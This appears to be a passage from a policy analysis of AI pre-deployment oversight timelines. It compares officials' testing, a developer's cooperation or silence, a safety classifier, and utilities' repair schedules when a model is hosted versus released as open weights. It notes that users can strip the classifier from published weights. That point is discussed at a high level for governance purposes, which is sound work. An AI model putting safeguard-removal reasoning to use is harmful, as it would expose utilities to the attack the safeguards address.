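Officials can start testing only when the model goes public on day 30. If they repeat the same steps at the same speed, they send a detailed concern on day 38. Even if the developer then cooperates fully, the new classifier is not ready until day 52, 22 days after launch. The process does at least leave a record that the developer admitted a possible danger and refused to let anyone check it. That could matter to a court or a large customer, but a developer desperate for revenue may not care. It might also give no notice next time, so the penalty for silence has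 to hurt the developer more than an embarrassing record would.

In another version, the developer cooperates but plans to publish the model's weights on day 30. The first 15 days go as before. Once the weights are public, the new classifier will be nearly useless because users can remove it. The most relevant result is therefore the 2 successes in 10 attempts without safeguards, and someone who modifies the model might succeed more often. The developer could offer the model only on its own servers at first, but nobody can make it do so.

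If the developer publishes the weights on schedule, the software's maker will have had the same 19 days' warning. Suppose the maker needs 90 days from day 11 to write a repair and get utilities to install it. The utilities would then not be safe from this attack until day 101, 71 days after publication. With a hosted model, the repair would take just as long, but the classifier would protect the utilities in the meantime. With open weights, the developer would have to give notice 71 days earlier for the repair to be in place on publication day. Utilities could still learn from the review on day 60 which attacks people had tried, but by then the developer could not restrict the model.
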